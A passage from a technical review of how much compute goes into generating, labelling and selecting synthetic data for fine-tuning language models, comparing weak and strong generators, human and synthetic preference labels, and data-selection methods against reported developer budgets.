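| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% |

These are relative gains, so for a model that scores 30%, a 6% gain is less than two percentage points. The trained models did not pick up the generator's flaws, since their own false positive rates were about the same with either dataset. When Bansal and colleagues took one solution per problem from each generator, the larger generator's data produced better models. They suspect that earlier researchers preferred strong generators because they compared equal numbers of samples.

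A second test matched the two generators on cost. Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per output token as Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Flash wrote 35 solutions for every one from Pro. Models trained on Flash's data outperformed those trained on Pro's by 31.6%, 14.4% and 10.9% at the same three sizes. They still did better when Flash wrote only five solutions per problem, at about 15% of the cost. A price ratio is a poor measure of the underlying compute. Extra samples also help coverage most when there is only one sample per problem, so the advantage would probably shrink at larger budgets, as it did with Gemma.

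The sampling formula leaves out the compute used to check solutions, which matters when a reward model has to process every one. With a 9B reward model, generating and checking a solution takes 36 units of compute with the 27B generator and 18 with the 9B one, so the budget allows two weak solutions for each strong one instead of three. With a 27B reward model, it allows only 1.5.

Results were less consistent without correct answers to check solutions against. The larger Gemma generator's data was slightly better, with or without filtering by a language model, while Flash's data was still better than Pro's. Flash's data was also better for chat instructions: Gemma2-9B scored 12.8% higher on IFEval, in relative terms, when trained on 35 Flash responses to each of 5,000 instructions than when trained on one Pro response to each. On programming problems, neither generator was better for every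 model and budget.

Later studies of generator choice rarely equalise compute. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) reports that small generators often suit small models better than large generators do. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), by contrast, the larger generator did better. Gemini 3 Pro completed 69% to 85% of the web tasks, depending on the environment, while Gemini 3 Flash completed only 17% to 53%. The quality of the recorded attempts seemed to matter more than their number. Reducing Pro's thinking budget raised its success rate in all six environments, so the setting that used less compute also gave better data.

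### Preference pairs from two weak models

Bansal and colleagues trained only on good responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested weak generators with DPO, which needs only a contrast between a better and a worse response. They started with the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model. Its developers had used strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, to respond to 271,000 prompts, and had paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the responses.

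Geng and colleagues kept the original prompts but generated new preference pairs without a judge, using Qwen2.5-3B for every chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B for every rejected one. This took about 6% of the original generation FLOPs. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks before DPO, 63.0 after training on the original data and 63.4 after training on the new pairs. The 0.4-point lead is too small to mean much, but matching the original data with so much less generation compute is a strong result.

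Paying for GPT-4o's labels would not have helped. They matched the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on them gave an average of 62.9.

The sizes of the two generators affect the results. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the model being trained, gave smaller gains than their gap predicted. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made the trained model worse. The 3B generator had almost the same benchmark average as the model it helped to train, so a developer training a much stronger model would probably need a larger generator.

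In the 50,000-pair example, generating every pair with one response from a 3B model and one from a 1.5B model would take about 0.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in total, or 4% of what best-of-8 takes. Training would then account for 93% of the compute. None of the search methods reduces generation compute nearly as much, although nobody has compared such pairs with pairs from tree search at equal total compute.

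### Human and synthetic labels for the same money

Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human and synthetic preference data. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and two candidate responses, and Qwen3-32B voted 32 times on which was better. At commercial token prices, a synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation. For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

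They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at each budget and had another language model compare the models' responses with reference responses. The gains from synthetic data came mostly within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. Human data did no better at any budget up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data for helpfulness, two of the three models beat their best result with synthetic data. None did for summarisation, where Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

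The $1.30 is the estimated cost of replacing the human datasets, which came from several sources with different costs. A language model also chose the winners, and this could favour data labelled by another language model. However, on 50 comparisons per task, the judging model agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The budgets exclude training, but at the rates assumed above, one DPO pass over 98,000 pairs would add only about $20.

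The judge probably used most of the compute for the synthetic data, since it had four times as many parameters as the generator and voted 32 times. On average, 91.9% of its votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, so a single vote would have given the same label about 92% of the time. The compute saved could have been used to generate more pairs, though these might not have helped because the synthetic results had already levelled off.

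Splitting $13,000 between the two sources did not help either. On average, the mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone.

### When choosing the data repays its cost

Developers often start with more examples than they want to train on, and choosing among them takes compute. The main studies of this compute use cover supervised fine-tuning, but the accounting is the same for preference pairs. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) set a single compute limit for selection and training combined, and trained over 600 models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

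They compared four ways to score examples against a target task. BM25 counts shared words, and an embedding method uses a small model to compare meanings. A perplexity method measures how well a 7B model predicts each example. LESS uses the same 7B model to estimate how training on an example would change performance on the target. The last two columns compare the compute used for selection with the compute for one training pass over the whole pool of roughly 100 million tokens.

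| Method | Selection cost in FLOPs | Share of a full pass, 7B model | Share of a full pass, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 × 10⁸ | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Embedding | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 33% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 176% | 16% |

LESS selected the best data when only training compute was counted. When selection compute was included, LESS used more compute than training the 7B model on the full dataset, and the two low-compute methods performed best for the 7B and 13B models. Perplexity and LESS became competitive only for the 70B model. From fitted curves, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the selecting model for perplexity to be worth the extra compute, and about 10 times as large for LESS.

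Reuse can also make compute-heavy selection worthwhile. LESS can compute its features for the pool once and use them for many target tasks. With a 7B selector, it matched the best lower-compute methods when 10 tasks shared the feature computation and beat them when 20 did. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) describes a method designed for this kind of sharing. The method used 69% less selection compute than LESS across four pools and three targets.

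Luo and colleagues give a simple test for whether selection saves compute at all. If selection costs a fraction ρ of a full training run, and the chosen data needs a fraction α of that run's tokens, the saving requires

$$\rho < 1-\alpha$$

Perplexity selection for a 7B model takes 33% as much compute as training on the full dataset (ρ = 0.33), so it saves compute only if the developer trains on less than 67% of the tokens. LESS can't save compute at that size. Luo and colleagues point out that a random subset easily does, so a selection method also has to beat random data at the same total compute.

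Many methods fail that second test. Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million to train Llama 2 7B for seven tasks. Training on a random selection, balanced across data sources, gave an average score of 47.5. Selecting by two perplexity rules gave 36.6 and 41.3, and only two of the six selection methods beat random selection. The best, RDS+, scored 50.9. It compares examples with the target tasks using the internal representations of the model that the developer plans to train.

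Even RDS+ was worth its compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more, because it must process the whole pool however few examples it keeps. Processing an example takes a sixth of the compute of training on it for two epochs, so processing 5.8 million examples takes as much compute as training on about 970,000 of similar length. That overhead is huge for a dataset of 10,000 examples but reasonable for one of a million. Smaller models also selected data well, and using one would reduce this overhead.

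The budget can also change which examples are worth choosing. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) tests a selection method that accounts for the training budget. In a small experiment with GPT-2, the method gave lower perplexity than the baselines at every budget. A subset chosen for a short run may therefore be wrong for a long one.

### What developers say they spent

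*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes rejection sampling in which a reward model picks the best of typically 10 to 30 responses per prompt. Sharing the stored prompt among responses and improving memory management more than doubled throughput. The description gives this speed-up but not the GPU time. Models then made further passes over the data to classify topics and score quality and difficulty.

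The report's main fine-tuning data averages 536 tokens of context and 310 of final response per example. If the generator is as large as the model being trained and processes the context once, generating 10 to 30 responses takes roughly 1.4 to 3.9 times as many FLOPs as one training pass over the finished example. The reward model and the later scoring passes would add to this.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that creating the supervised datasets took 5,000 GPU-hours, while the training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 101,000 and 41,000. Data creation is about 3% of the total if responses generated during reinforcement learning are counted as training, as they are here. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, found that generating responses took most of the time and energy in reinforcement learning.

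The same study reports about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD MI250X chips for Olmo 3's synthetic data. This total covers supervised examples, DPO data and the filtering of prompts for reinforcement learning. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives 56 days on 1,024 H100s for the 32B reasoning model, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours, with about nine of those days for post-training. The two totals are not directly comparable, because an MI250X is much slower than an H100 and the data served several models. But the 56-day figure leaves out a very large amount of compute, since the synthetic data was produced on a different machine.

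Development can use more compute than generating the final dataset. *It's All Training* (2026) reports 16,044 H100-hours spent on a synthetic corpus for training models from scratch. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 of those hours, and the rest went to development. Divided among the four models trained on the corpus, those 6,145 hours come to about 1,536 per model, and each further model lowers that share. The total excludes calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied training data for the helper models.

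*RODS* (2026), a method that writes new tasks for a tool-using agent while it trains, used 448 GPU-hours to write the tasks and another 448 to train the agent. About 800 active examples matched pipelines that used 17,000, which the paper describes as a twentyfold gain in data efficiency. That gain is only in the number of examples, and writing the tasks doubled the GPU-hours compared with training alone.

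Developers also have to decide whether to count compute that somebody else used. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) separates the compute used to train a teacher model from the compute used to run it, and either, both or neither can go into the total. Someone who uses an existing open model as the generator usually needs compute only to run it. Someone who downloads a finished preference dataset doesn't need compute for either. The builder's compute still matters when judging whether the work was worthwhile overall, as Luo and colleagues note about public selection indexes.

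Full accounts of compute remain rare, even in comparisons about compute. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a model's training on its own responses. Many recent papers claim that this method beats GRPO, but a survey of that literature, done with the help of a language model, found none that compared the two in FLOPs.
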